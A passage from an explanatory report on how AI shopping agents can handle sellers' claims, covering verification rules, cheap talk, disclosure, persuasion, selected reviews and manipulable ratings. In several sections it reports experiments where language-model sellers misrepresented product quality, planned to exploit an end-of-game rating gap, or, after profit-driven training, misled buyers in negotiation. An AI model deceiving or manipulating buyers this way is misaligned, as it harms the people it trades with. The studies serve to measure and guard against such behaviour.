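where t is the user's gain from this seller and c is the cost of checking it. For X, t − c is equally likely to be anything from $1 to $51. With s at $31, it falls short of s 60% of the time, and the agent gets $31 from the rival. The other 40% of the time it averages $41. The overall average is $35, which matches X's average gain unchecked.

Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that the favored candidate should be the one with the highest break-even value, and that this value should be the threshold. Here the agent favors X and sets the threshold at $31. To pass it, Y must claim a gain of more than $35 and Z more than $32.

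If Y claims $30 and Z claims $28, the agent buys from X without a check, whatever X has claimed. If Y claims $45, its claim is worth $41 after the checking cost, so the agent compares it with the others. If X claims $48, which is worth $39 after its own checking cost, the agent checks Y and buys from Y if the claim is true. If X claims $52, the agent checks X instead.

Sellers cannot win a sale by exaggerating under this rule. X gets the sale regardless of its claim when both rivals fall short, and otherwise it must pass a check to win. Y and Z must always pass a check to win. A high claim gets a seller checked, but the claim must be true to pass. Low claims from Y and Z send the sale to X, so neither gains by understating its product.

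Under this rule, the user averages $38.51 after paying for checks, compared with $35 from always buying from X unchecked and $36.35 from always checking the highest claim. The first best is $41.83. The rule saves money mainly because the agent checks nothing in the 45% of cases where neither Y nor Z gets past the threshold.

The agent has to commit to checking, even if sellers who expect checks tell the truth. If it stopped spending the $4 to confirm Y's claim, Y would start to exaggerate. A seller whose product is below the threshold loses the sale whether it is honest or bluffs, so it gains nothing by being honest. A small penalty for failing a check, such as exclusion from the agent's next few purchases, would give it a reason to be honest.

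A candidate is more likely to be favored if it has a better or less uncertain expected value, or if it is more expensive to check. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that candidates may therefore try to make themselves harder to check. In the example, suppose X cost only $1 to check, which would lower its break-even value to $19. Y could then become the favored seller by raising its own checking cost from $4 to $9, which would raise its break-even value from $16 to $21, even though its average gain would still be $10 below X's. A shop could raise the cost by refusing returns or withholding samples from testing laboratories. A developer could resist this by basing the threshold on the normal cost of checking that kind of product, but the rule would then no longer be exactly optimal.

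### When evidence is worth its price

Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that the price is fixed and that the decision-maker arranges any check itself. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller whose software sets each user's price from its own data about what the product is worth to that user. The user's agent sees the price and has its own estimate of the value. It can accept, refuse, or pay for evidence of what the seller's data show.

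The user instructs the agent to buy only if the user keeps some minimum share of the estimated value. Suppose that share is 20%, and the seller's data are equally likely to show a value of $100 or $60. The highest price the agent can accept is $80 in the first case and $48 in the second. Without the data, it has to use the average value of $80, so its limit is $64. In Xie's model, the agent's payoff is the amount by which the price falls below its limit, or zero if it refuses to buy.

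| Price | Payoff without evidence | Average payoff with evidence, before its cost | Most the agent should pay for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | $19 | $19 | $0 |
| $60 | $4 | $10 | $6 |
| $70 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| $85 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Evidence is worth buying only when it could change the decision. The agent would buy at $45 and refuse at $85 no matter what the data showed. The table assumes that the price reveals nothing about the data. If the seller charged more whenever its data were favorable, the agent could infer from the price whether they were favorable, without paying to see them.

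Xie distinguishes evidence about the seller's data from proof that its software followed a declared pricing rule. Suppose the seller promises to leave the user 20% of the value, estimates that value at $100 and charges $80. If the agent estimates the value at $90, the same 20% rule means it will pay at most $72, so it refuses. Proof that the software followed the rule would not change that decision, but evidence about the data might, if it raised the agent's estimate to $100. Neither kind proves what the product is worth to the user. Sellers may also provide too little evidence, because they pay for it but do not count the checking costs it saves buyers.

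Language models do not reliably make this calculation. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, in which eight models chose between coffee products in a simulated shop and had to request each detail separately. With a vague goal, the models chose the coffee with the lowest price per unit of weight in 89% of sessions when requests were free, but in only 29% when each request carried a simulated cost of $10. When the goal specifically asked for the lowest price by weight, the same cost reduced the share only from 94% to 83%.

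In the vague and costly condition, the models often did not look up the package's weight or the cents in its price. Showing dollars and cents separately is artificial, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the full price in one field. The models could still skip looking up the weight.

The 29% is not simply a failure, because few shoppers would pay $10 of real money to find a slightly cheaper coffee. If the money were real, the models that kept paying under the specific goal would be harder to defend. The experiment does show that rewording the goal can greatly change how much a model checks. A developer who wants checking to depend on its cost and likely benefit may have to calculate both outside the model.

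The order of the listings also affects what a model checks. In a separate study of five models over 7,000 sessions, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that the models searched more extensively than human shoppers. The models were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, though this effect was smaller than in people, and unlike people they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. A platform that controls the ranking therefore has some influence over which claims an agent checks.

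### Claims with money behind them

Some qualities come to light only after the purchase, when the buyer can no longer choose another seller but can still punish a false claim. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies a prize that goes to one of several similar candidates on the basis of their claims, with a limited penalty if the winner's claim proves false. When there are many candidates, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then picks from the shortlist at random. When there are few, the highest claim wins, but the rule limits how high or low a claim can be. Both rules reduce what a candidate can gain by exaggerating.

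A warranty is one such penalty. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested a warranty in a simulated market where OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the sellers and buyers. Each seller secretly chose to make a high-quality or low-quality product, then chose which quality to advertise. The platform set the price based on the advertised quality. A seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality sale, $1 on an honest low-quality sale and $6 by selling a low-quality product as high-quality. A deceived buyer lost $4.

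In one version of the market, buyers could judge sellers only by their past ratings, which appeared after a delay. In the other, sellers could also stake $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the stake if it was false. A successful challenge turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss and left the buyer $3 ahead. On these figures, a seller earns less on average by staking a false claim than by honestly selling high quality once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

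| Average per run (five runs each) | Ratings only | Ratings and stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 357 | 462 |
| Misrepresented products sold | 46 | 14 |
| Total seller profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Total buyer gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Misrepresented products fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, and sellers as a group also earned more. Ratings alone gave sellers little reason to stay honest near the end of the simulation, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. The researchers asked sellers in the ratings-only market about their plans, and all of them intended to take advantage of this.

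The size of the improvement is uncertain. Lei and colleagues ran further tests in which sellers could exchange messages, some of which described financial pressure. Misrepresented sales in the ratings-only market fell to between 7 and 10 per run, a larger drop than stakes had produced in the main experiment. Stakes reduced them further, to zero when the messages described rising platform fees and to one when they described debt. When the messages described a price war, there were 8 misrepresented sales with stakes and 10 without, a small difference given how much the runs varied. Buyers still gained more with stakes under all three kinds of pressure.

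GPT-4o is also well behind current models, which might find ways around the stakes or be better at deciding when to challenge. The simulation made enforcement easy, because buyers learned the true quality after every purchase and a justified challenge always succeeded. A real seller could dispute the challenge, delay payment or close the shop. A stake held by the platform or a payment company guards against the last two, but somebody still has to decide whether the claim was false. That is feasible for a claim of 30 hours of battery life but much harder for "comfortable all day". For comfort, a free return is a better guarantee, since the user decides whether the headphones are good enough and the seller bears the cost if they are not.

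## What sellers reveal and what they withhold

Checks, warranties and free returns cost money, so an agent will make many purchases without them and rely on what sellers tell it. A seller can easily invent praise but not a laboratory certificate, so the agent should interpret the two differently.

### Praise that costs nothing

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. "Unbelievably comfortable" is an example. If an agent were even slightly more likely to buy headphones described this way than ones described as "fairly comfortable", every seller would use the stronger phrase, and it would no longer distinguish good pairs from bad ones. Discounting the phrase therefore doesn't help, and the agent may as well ignore it. The argument weakens if exaggeration costs the seller something, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* assumes.

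Talk can carry some information when the seller's interests partly match the buyer's. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed party that wants the buyer to choose differently from what is best for the buyer, but only up to a point. They showed that the informed party can convey no more than a range in which the truth lies. (Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (2021) repairs the proof and confirms the theorem.)

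In the earlier cloud storage example, the user needs up to 100 gigabytes and the provider always wants to sell 20 more than the user needs. Suppose the agent sets no cap and asks the provider how much the user needs. An exact answer isn't credible, because if the provider expected the agent to believe its answer, it would add 20 to the true figure. It can credibly convey at most whether the need is above or below 10 gigabytes, and the agent then buys 55 if the need is above 10 and 5 if it is below. When the need is exactly 10, the provider would like to sell 30, which is equally far from both amounts, so it has no reason to lie about which side of 10 the need is on. If the provider wanted to oversell by 25 or more, it could credibly convey nothing.

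With no information, the agent would buy 50 gigabytes and the average squared error would be 833. Asking the provider reduces this to 608. The cap of 80 gigabytes reduces it to 293, and the agent doesn't have to believe anything the provider says.

A seller that wants the sale whatever the product's quality is a harder case. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018) gives a general test for such sellers. Talk can bring the seller a given payoff only if some way of informing the buyer would secure at least that payoff, whatever the buyer learned. Suppose the agent would not buy a pair of headphones on the evidence it already has. Any way of informing it must sometimes deliver bad news, and after bad news it still won't buy. No way of informing the agent guarantees a sale, so the seller gains nothing by talking.

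### Claims that one thing is better than another

A seller's comparisons can be credible even when its praise is not. A shop that earns the same on two pairs of headphones, and only wants the user to buy one of them, has no reason to recommend the worse pair. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) gives an example in which each of two products' quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. Without advice, the buyer expects a quality of 0.5 from either product and buys half of the time. If the seller names the better product, the buyer expects a quality of 0.67 from it and buys two-thirds of the time. The buyer's average outcome rises from 0.63 to 0.72, close to the 0.75 that a buyer who knew both qualities would average.

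Comparisons between features of one product can work too, even if the seller cares much more about one feature. Another of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples can be adapted to headphones. The maker knows how well a pair blocks noise and how comfortable it is, and each score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The maker wants the agent to think highly of both, but gains four times as much from an extra point for noise blocking as from one for comfort. If the agent took emphasis at face value, the maker would emphasize noise blocking every time.

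The agent can remove this incentive by changing how it interprets the two claims. When the maker emphasizes noise blocking, the agent should raise its estimate of that feature only from 5 to 5.6 and lower its estimate of comfort from 5 to 2.6. When the maker emphasizes comfort, the agent should raise its estimate of comfort to 7.4 and lower its estimate of noise blocking to 4.4. Both claims are then worth the same to the maker, since 4 × 5.6 + 2.6 and 4 × 4.4 + 7.4 both equal 25, so the maker gains nothing by making the false one.

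Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that a seller can make some credible comparison however lopsided its interests are, as long as the buyer knows those interests and they don't depend on the product's true quality. An agent could therefore ignore "excellent sound" but still learn from "better for flights than for running". It would need a rough idea of which claim the seller would rather make, which is easier to guess than the seller's exact profit.

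A seller's product comparisons become less reliable when it fears that the user will buy nothing. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che and colleagues study an adviser who agrees with the buyer about which option is best but is keener for the buyer to choose something. The adviser sometimes panders by recommending a worse option that the buyer is more likely to accept. For example, a shop might recommend a famous brand over a better but obscure one that the agent would probably refuse. Chung and Harbaugh tested biased recommendations in a laboratory and concluded that disclosing an expert's incentives can improve communication but doesn't ensure unbiased advice. Telling the agent about a shop's commissions would help it interpret the shop's recommendations, but the shop could still pander.

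### Facts that a seller can leave out

Some statements, such as a certified battery test, are hard to fake, but a seller can still leave them out. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom modeled a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data but cannot misreport it, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year. Both concluded that a sufficiently skeptical buyer can get the salesman to reveal everything.

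Suppose every pair of headphones has a certified battery life of 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours, all equally likely, and each seller decides whether to publish its certificate. If nobody published, the agent would assume the average of 25 hours, so sellers with 30 or 40 hours would do better by publishing. The silent sellers would then average 15 hours, so those with 20 would publish too. Only sellers with 10 hours would stay silent, so the agent would know the battery life of every pair. Economists call this process "unraveling".

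The agent can produce the same result directly by treating a missing certificate as a battery life of 10 hours. Ignoring certificates because sellers control them would be a mistake here. Assuming an average battery life when a certificate is missing would also be a mistake, because the worst sellers could then pass as average by publishing nothing. The agent has to know in advance which facts to look for so that it notices when a page leaves one out.

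Milgrom's result requires that disclosure costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when a seller is withholding evidence. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed what happens when a seller may not have the evidence. Suppose half of the sellers have never had their batteries tested, and the agent can't tell which. A seller with a certified 10 or 20 hours can pass for an untested one by staying silent. The silent sellers are then the untested ones, whose batteries average 25 hours, and the tested ones with 10 or 20, whose batteries average 15. The untested group is twice as large, so the agent should expect about 22 hours from a silent seller. A seller with 20 hours therefore does better by staying silent, and unraveling stops there.

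If only one seller in ten were untested, silence would indicate about 15 hours, and every seller with a certified 20 hours would publish. How an agent should interpret silence therefore depends on how many sellers have test results. An agent that always took silence to mean 10 hours would push more sellers to publish, and might persuade untested sellers to get a test if it was cheap. Until they did, its user would miss some good headphones from small makers that had never paid for a test.

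### Tests that the seller designs

A seller who can't fake or hide a test result may still be able to influence the buyer by choosing the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case and must report everything the investigation finds. The judge initially believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can get 60% of defendants convicted, even though the judge knows how the investigation was designed and why.

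The same numbers can describe a purchase. Suppose a product has a 30% chance of being good. The user gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one, so without more information the agent shouldn't buy. The seller commissions a test and publishes the result. The seller's best test passes every good product and 3 in 7 bad ones. Out of 100 products, all 30 good ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 bad ones. A product that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being good, which is just enough for the agent to buy, because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent buyer does what the seller wants. The seller makes a sale 60% of the time, and the user gains nothing on average.

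No test could do better for the seller. If the agent reasons correctly, its belief that the product is good must average 30% across the possible results. The agent buys only when it is at least 50% sure, so it can buy at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time. A failed test proves that the product is bad, because the seller has no reason to let a good product fail. An agent can therefore trust a bad result from a test the seller designed much more than a good one.

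The user does better if the agent commits in advance to a stricter standard. If the agent buys only when its confidence is at least t, the seller can sell at most 0.3/t of the time, and the user's average gain is 0.3 × (2 − 1/t).

| How sure the agent must be | Bad products that pass | Chance of a sale | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 11% | 37.5% | 0.225 |
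| 100% | none | 30% | 0.300 |

For example, if the agent requires an 80% chance that a product is good, all 30 good products pass along with 7.5 bad ones, so the gain over 100 products is 30 − 7.5 = 22.5. If the agent requires certainty, the seller can sell only by revealing everything, so the agent buys all the good products and no bad ones.

These gains depend on the agent keeping to its standard. Suppose a seller offers a test that leaves the agent 60% sure. Buying would bring the user an average gain of 0.2, so an agent that considers each purchase separately will buy. A seller who expects this has no reason to offer a better test. The seller also has to know the agent's standard before designing the test. If the seller designs it for human shoppers who buy when they are 50% sure, a stricter agent won't buy, and the user will gain nothing, the same as the average gain from buying.

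Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the seller makes a commitment too. It chooses the test before it knows any more than the buyer does, and it can't distort or conceal the result. A standard test whose results the laboratory itself publishes comes close to this, but a "clinically proven" label doesn't if the seller could have repeated the study until it succeeded.

An agent that demands certainty will never buy if no test is perfect. Suppose the best available test lets 5% of bad products through. The agent can then be at most 89.6% sure that a product that passes is good, so if it requires 90%, it never buys and its user gains nothing. If it requires 89%, the user gains 0.26. A developer who doesn't know how good the tests can be should set the standard well below the limit, because the user loses little if it is slightly too low but loses the whole gain if it is slightly too high. If tests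 are expensive, a strict standard may also leave the seller with too few sales to pay for one.

Frechette (2017) reported laboratory experiments in which people acting as senders with commitment gave more information when receivers were more demanding, as the theory predicts. However, they conveyed more than the theory predicts when the information was verifiable and less when it was not.

### Evidence picked from a larger sample

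Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out the case where a seller collects ten reviews and shows only the best one. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) ask whether a shopping platform should show buyers a random review or let the seller pick one. The buyer may even prefer the seller's pick, as long as the buyer knows how many reviews the seller chose from.

In their model, each review equals the product's true quality plus random noise. If a single review's noise is below some level with probability F, the noise in the best of k reviews is below that level with probability F to the power k. The best review therefore tends to overstate quality, which the buyer can correct for. Selecting the best review also changes the spread of its noise, which determines how much the buyer learns.

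Suppose the noise in each review is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten reviews is then about 1.54 points too high on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.59. An agent that subtracts 1.54 therefore gets a more accurate estimate from the merchant's best review than from a random one. Averaging all ten reviews would be more accurate still, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

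Whether selection helps the buyer depends on the shape of the noise. It helps when extremely high readings are rare enough that the best of several tends to fall in a narrow band. Di Tillio and colleagues show that selection helps at every acceptance standard exactly when −log(−log F) is convex, where F is the noise's cumulative distribution function. Exponential noise has a longer upper tail, and the best of ten readings has a standard deviation of 1.24, compared with 1 for a single reading, so selection hurts. With some other shapes, selection helps buyers who are hard to convince and hurts those who are easy to convince, or the reverse.

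Star ratings fit this model poorly because they stop at five. Suppose half of a good product's reviewers give it five stars, compared with 30% of a bad product's. A random five-star review is then modest evidence that the product is good. But a merchant with ten reviews to choose from can show a five-star one 99.9% of the time if the product is good and 97% of the time if it is bad. The agent therefore learns almost nothing from the rating the merchant shows, though the text of the review might still help.

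The agent also has to know how selective the seller was. Suppose the noise in reviews is normally distributed, and half of merchants show a random review while the other half show the best of ten. An agent that can't tell which merchants are which can subtract only the average bias. Its remaining error has a standard deviation about 1.12 times what it would be if every review were random. Di Tillio and colleagues find more generally that uncertainty about selection tends to harm the buyer. Selection may help or hurt a buyer who is unaware of it, because the evidence may be better but the buyer judges it by the wrong standard.

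A platform could therefore help agents by publishing how many reviews a featured review was chosen from. Without that number, it is much harder for an agent to judge how much to discount the featured review, though an agent that could read the other reviews would rarely need the featured one.

### Several sellers at once

Competition doesn't make praise more informative, since ten sellers who all write "excellent" tell the agent no more than one does. But it can give sellers a reason to choose tests that reveal more. Suppose two sellers each offer a product with a 30% chance of being good, and each designs its own graded test. A grade that leaves the agent 50% sure the product is good loses the sale to a rival's grade that leaves it 55% sure.

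In equilibrium, each product fails its test 57% of the time and otherwise earns a grade that leaves the agent between 50% and 88% sure the product is good. Within that range, a seller's chance of winning is proportional to how sure the agent is, so neither seller gains by changing its test. An agent that buys the better prospect, without committing to a stricter standard, gains 0.28 for its user on average, whereas with one seller it would gain nothing. The first best, or highest possible average gain, is 0.51, so competition only partly substitutes for commitment.

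Du, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Information Design for Searchers with Uncertain Alternatives*, add a buyer who can pay to inspect a product after reading its advertisement. They assume that the law keeps advertisements truthful, though sellers may still be vague. The buyer first inspects whichever product seems most worth inspecting. Du and colleagues show that a seller can treat all of its rivals as a single alternative of uncertain value. They also identify an equilibrium for two sellers under certain assumptions about product values. Earlier work had found an equilibrium only as the number of sellers approached infinity.

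Later inspection encourages early disclosure. Suppose a product has a 30% chance of being worth $50 to the user and is otherwise worth nothing, and inspection costs $3. Without an advertisement, inspecting it is worthwhile only if the user's best alternative is worth less than $40, because at $40 a 30% chance of gaining $10 more just covers the cost. If the advertisement reveals that the product is good, that limit rises to $47. Full disclosure is therefore the seller's best policy here, since it wins more sales for a good product, and a bad one wouldn't have sold after an inspection anyway. If the worse version were still worth $20, the seller might prefer to be vague.

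### How skeptical language models are

The theory assumes a buyer who understands the seller's motives. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested how language models deal with a seller who has a reason to mislead them. In each trial, two copies of the same model bargained over a grocery item, such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer had a private maximum price and the seller had a private minimum. In each of up to six rounds, both named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's bid met or exceeded the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

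The researchers varied who knew the other side's limit. A party that didn't know the limit was told only the range it came from. They ran 80 trials per condition for each of five models. GPT-5.2 then rated the informed party's honesty and the uninformed party's credulity from 0 to 4. An honesty score of 1 means misleading but technically true. A credulity score of 0 means the party ignores its opponent's claims, 2 means it evaluates them critically, and 3 means it tends to trust them.

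| Model | Informed seller's honesty | Uninformed buyer's credulity | Buyer's share of the gains, both informed | Buyer's share, only seller informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 2.58 | 52% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 2.28 | 56% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 2.25 | 53% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 2.31 | 50% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 2.48 | 56% | 58% |

A seller always benefits if the buyer overestimates its lowest price, so its claims about that price deserve no weight. None of the buyers came close to ignoring such claims. The buyers' credulity scores differed between the two judges, GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2. GLM 5.2 scored buyers just below 2 for three of the models. In a check of 20 trials, a researcher gave exactly the same score as GPT-5.2 only 27% of the time. Both judges scored informed parties well below the midpoint for honesty.

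Uninformed buyers did better than informed ones, although bargaining theory predicts that an informed seller will take most of the gains. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that 66% of the uninformed buyers' opening bids were below the seller's true minimum, because these buyers started near the low end of the range they had been given. Their ignorance worked like a commitment to a tough position. Informed sellers also opened less aggressively and conceded more when facing uninformed buyers than when facing informed ones. When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, the uninformed buyer kept about half of its advantage, so much of the effect came from the offers.

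This protection may not carry over to shopping. The buyers had an accurate range for the seller's minimum price, which real agents often lack, and they knew what the product was worth to them. Each model also faced only a copy of itself. OpenAI's Dots runs on newer models than these.

The buyer did much worse against a seller trained to make money. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its profit as a seller. They did not reward deception, but under the harsher of two training methods, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.72 points when it knew the buyer's limit. On completed deals, the untrained buyer's average share of the gains fell from 63% to −3%, so on average it paid slightly more than the product was worth to it. The seller also closed fewer deals. Without the messages, the proportion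 of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 76% to 30%, which suggests that the seller's wording helped persuade the buyer to accept these prices. A price limit enforced by separate code would have blocked every purchase above the buyer's limit, whatever the seller wrote.

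## How far to discount a signal that sellers can inflate

Many signals an agent reads are harder to fake than praise but easier to fake than a laboratory certificate. For example, a seller can raise its star rating by soliciting reviews, but each extra tenth of a star takes money or effort. The inflated rating is still related to quality, so the agent has to decide how much weight to give it.

### How inflation depends on the weight

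Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model this decision. Each seller has a true quality and a "gaming ability", which is its skill at inflating the signal or its willingness to do so. The agent announces a weight, b, and sellers respond:

signal = quality + m × b × gaming ability.

m measures how easy the signal is to inflate in general. If b is zero, sellers gain nothing by inflating the signal, so it equals true quality. The more the agent relies on the signal, the more sellers inflate it.

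The agent estimates quality by multiplying the signal by b and adding a constant. The constant can correct for average inflation, so the user would lose nothing if every seller inflated by the same amount. The user is harmed when some sellers inflate more than others, because a mediocre pair of headphones from a skilled promoter can then have the same rating as an excellent pair from a maker that never asks for reviews.

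The user's loss is the average squared gap between the estimate and true quality. Suppose gaming ability is unrelated to quality. The estimate then has two errors. It reflects only a fraction b of the true differences in quality, so it misses the remaining 1 − b. It also includes some inflation, which is proportional to b because of the sellers' response and gets multiplied by b again in the estimate. Squaring and averaging these errors, and dividing by the variance of quality, gives

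loss = (1 − b)² + k²b⁴.

Here k, the signal's manipulability, is m times the spread of gaming ability divided by the spread of quality. Loss is scaled so that 0 is the first best and 1 is the user's loss if the agent ignores the signal and assumes every product is average.

The model applies to an agent that balances the signal against something else, such as price. If the agent always bought the highest-rated product, multiplying every rating by the same weight would change neither its choice nor the sellers' incentives.

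### Naive, fixed-point and committed weights

A naive developer estimates the weight from data collected before any purchase depended on the signal. In those data the signal equals quality, so the naive weight is 1.

After sellers adapt, the developer could collect new data and estimate the weight again. If sellers are responding to a weight of b, the weight that best fits the new data is 1/(1 + k²b²). A fixed-point rule uses the value of b for which this formula equals b, which is about 0.68 when k = 1.

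A developer who can commit to a weight chooses the one that minimizes the loss after sellers respond to it. With k = 1, that weight is about 0.59.

Frankel and Kartik divide the loss into two parts. Lost information is the error that would remain even if the agent made the best use of the inflated signal. Misuse is the extra error from using the signal in some other way.

| Rule, with k = 1 | Weight | Lost information | Misuse | Total loss |
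|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Committed | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If the agent ignores the signal, the signal stays perfectly informative, but the agent doesn't use it. The naive rule does exactly as badly as ignoring it, and would do worse if k were above 1.

There is no misuse at the fixed point, so a small change in the weight adds very little. Cutting the weight by 0.01 increases misuse by about 0.0004 but reduces lost information by about 0.0064, because sellers inflate less. Each further cut adds more misuse and prevents less information loss, until the two changes are equal at a weight of 0.59.

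Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces the credit a seller gets for better quality by 14% and the credit for better gaming by 25%. The credit for gaming falls more because it depends on the square of the weight.

The best weight is never zero in this model. A weight of 0.1 reduces the first term of the loss from 1 to 0.81. Inflation adds only k² × 0.0001 to the loss, or 0.01 even when k is 10.

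### Easier inflation and worse sellers

| Manipulability, k | Fixed-point weight | Committed weight | Naive loss | Fixed-point loss | Committed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

As manipulability rises, both weights fall towards zero, and the committed weight falls to about 79% of the fixed-point weight. The fixed-point weight satisfies 1 − b = k²b³ and the committed weight satisfies 1 − b = 2k²b³, so a developer can find the committed weight by doing the fixed-point calculation with the variance due to inflation doubled.

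Most of the benefit comes from taking inflation into account at all. Commitment reduces the fixed-point loss by at most about 9% when sellers' ability to game the signal is unrelated to quality.

Commitment matters more if the worst sellers inflate the most. Frankel and Kartik consider this plausible for fake reviews, because an unscrupulous seller may also make a worse product. The headphones example has the same pattern, since inflation adds 7 points to the description of the worst pair, C, and only 1 point to that of the best, A. If the correlation between quality and gaming ability is −0.5 and k is 1, commitment reduces the loss by 19%, from 0.53 to 0.43. If the correlation is +0.5, inflation is a sign of quality, and the loss with commitment is only 0.15. The weight the agent commits to hardly changes, at 0.56 in the first case and 0.61 in the second.

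A strong negative correlation can even call for a weight above 1. When poor sellers inflate and good ones don't, the gap between their signals shrinks, and the agent has to widen it again. In an extreme case from Frankel and Kartik, the correlation is close to −1 and k is just above 0.25. The fixed-point weight is then about 4. At that weight, poor sellers inflate just enough to look like good ones, so the user does no better than if the agent ignored the signal. If the agent instead commits to a weight of about 2, the user gets close to the first best.

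### Holding to a lower weight

With k = 1 and the committed weight of 0.59, sellers inflate so little that a fresh analysis of their data would put the best weight at 0.74. If the developer switched to 0.74, sellers would inflate more, and further retraining would bring the weight back to the fixed point of 0.68.

Retraining may never settle on a stable weight. If sellers respond fully in every round, retraining converges in this model only when k is below 2. With k = 4, a developer who starts from the naive weight ends up alternating between weights of about 0.93 and 0.07.

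Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a similar cycle with three signals, using numbers chosen to make manipulation very damaging. The standard method had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining cut the error to 1,491, the next round raised it to 4,215, and the swings continued. A rule that anticipated people's responses had an error of 6.9. Ignoring all three signals would have given an error of about 10 on the same numbers, not much worse than that rule.

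A developer also needs a large enough share of the market to influence sellers. Frankel and Kartik point out that in a competitive market the fixed point may be the outcome, because a buyer who underuses information is at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally large agents served every shopper, k was 1, and sellers responded to the average of the two weights. If each developer chose the best weight for its own users, both would settle on about 0.63, between the committed and fixed-point weights.

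An agent that makes only a tiny share of purchases has no effect on how much sellers inflate a signal, so committing to a low weight would only make its estimates worse. It should use whatever weight best fits the signals that sellers already produce for other buyers. This applies to most of today's agents, at least for signals that human shoppers also see.

### Several signals at once

An agent usually has more than one signal, and some are harder to inflate than others. Suppose it has a star rating with k = 1 and a return rate that sellers cannot change. The return rate tracks quality, but with noise as large as the true differences between products.

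| Rule | Weight on rating | Weight on return rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Return rate only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed point | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Committed | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The naive rule gives the return rate no weight because the rating was a perfect guide before sellers inflated it. This rule does much worse than one that ignores the rating. Committing to a lower weight on the rating also means giving the return rate more weight than the data seem to justify.

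*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) studies an intermediary that combines several features into one score for a decision-maker. The party being scored can distort each feature, and only that party knows how easily. The score that leads to the most accurate decisions underweights some features to discourage distortion and overweights others so that it is right on average.

This arrangement also makes commitment easier. The intermediary commits to a formula, and the decision-maker then responds to the score however seems best. Because the decision-maker sees only the total, it can't give more weight to a feature that the formula underweights. A shopping agent could work similarly if a separate program calculated the score and passed only that score to the language model.

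### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested weights of this kind on people in Nairobi. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 measures of how they used their phones. It imitated the apps that lenders in Kenya use to set credit limits from such data. Like sellers, the participants could gain by changing what the app recorded.

In some weeks the app paid a flat amount, which showed how people normally behaved. In other weeks it paid for a single behavior at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call, to measure how easily people could change that behavior. The number of texts sent was 49 times more responsive to payment than the number of people called during working hours. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th, which fits the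 model's assumption that people differ in ability.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the researchers held focus groups to find the best ways to manipulate each measure and discussed such methods with participants when they joined. This made the study a harder test of the rules.

In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted that they had a characteristic such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned them either a standard rule or a "strategy-robust" one designed to account for manipulation. They also randomized whether participants saw the formula. For income, the robust rule reduced the weight on outgoing texts by 73% and on outgoing calls, which are harder to manipulate, by 13%. It also used evening texts instead of incoming texts.

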